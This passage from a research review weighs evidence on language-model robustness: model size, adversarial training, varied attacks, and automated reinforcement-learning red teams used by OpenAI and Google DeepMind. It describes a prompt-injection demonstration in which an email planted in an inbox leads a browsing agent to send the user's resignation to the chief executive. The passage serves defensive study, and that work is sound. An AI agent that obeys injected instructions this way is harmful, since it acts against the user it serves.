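Larger models are not necessarily harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues found that, without safety training, larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not on others. Larger models tended to be more robust in Niloy and Rahaman's test, but it covered only seven models, too few to establish a link or rule one out.

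Larger models seem to benefit more from adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, although each example took more computation. Their robustness also transferred better to attacks near the end of the text, but even the largest models, with about 12 billion parameters, failed when the attack moved to the start.

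Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, doubling the computation for both adversarial training and the attack favoured the attacker. The defender did worse still when the attack was missing from training. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from spam classifiers.

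The case for training on more varied attacks rests on weaker evidence. R2D2 was trained against one family of attacks, so its failures show that one was too few but not how many would be enough. Hu and colleagues' gains from more varied prompts don't settle this either, because they tested on the same kind of prompts they trained on. As with KataGo's rings, a direct test would change only how varied the training attacks are, here by changing the number of families, and then attack every model with a family that none had seen.

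### Automated red teams in the training loop

Developers have begun to replace fixed lists of attacks with attackers that keep learning. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for OpenAI's web browser, in which an AI agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find injections that work on the agent. The company says it then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail" (quoted in ITPro).

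This allows much longer interactions than the single messages in most earlier tests. In eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI says the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the agent read the inbox to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

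OpenAI trained the next version of the agent directly on attacks like this one, so resistance to that email would not be evidence of transfer. To measure transfer, a developer would have to withhold a whole family of injections from both the automated attacker and the agent. Otherwise, a test with the same attacker mostly measures how well training covered the attacks it can find.

OpenAI's strategy depends less on transfer than on finding and fixing new attacks before criminals use them widely. The company has admitted that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Researchers beat updated versions of KataGo by training against frozen copies, and frequent updates give an attacker less time to do this. Frequent updates help less if attackers can easily find an attack that still works after each one.

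Google DeepMind has also fine-tuned its models on injection attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defences with fixed attacks and then with adaptive ones, and it also tests the adversarially fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks are a harder test than replayed old ones, but they can show transfer only if they find prompts of a kind missing from the fine-tuning data.

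An automated attacker may also generalise to goals it was not trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write attacks for any goal described in words. They held back a set of goals involving kinds of misbehaviour that safety datasets seldom include, and scored attacks on those goals with detectors not used in training. The trained attacker did better on the unseen goals than the same model before training. A developer could use such a tool to extend training to new harms without first collecting examples of each. But Padmakumar and colleagues did not hold back any methods of attack, and they did not train a model to defend against their attacker.
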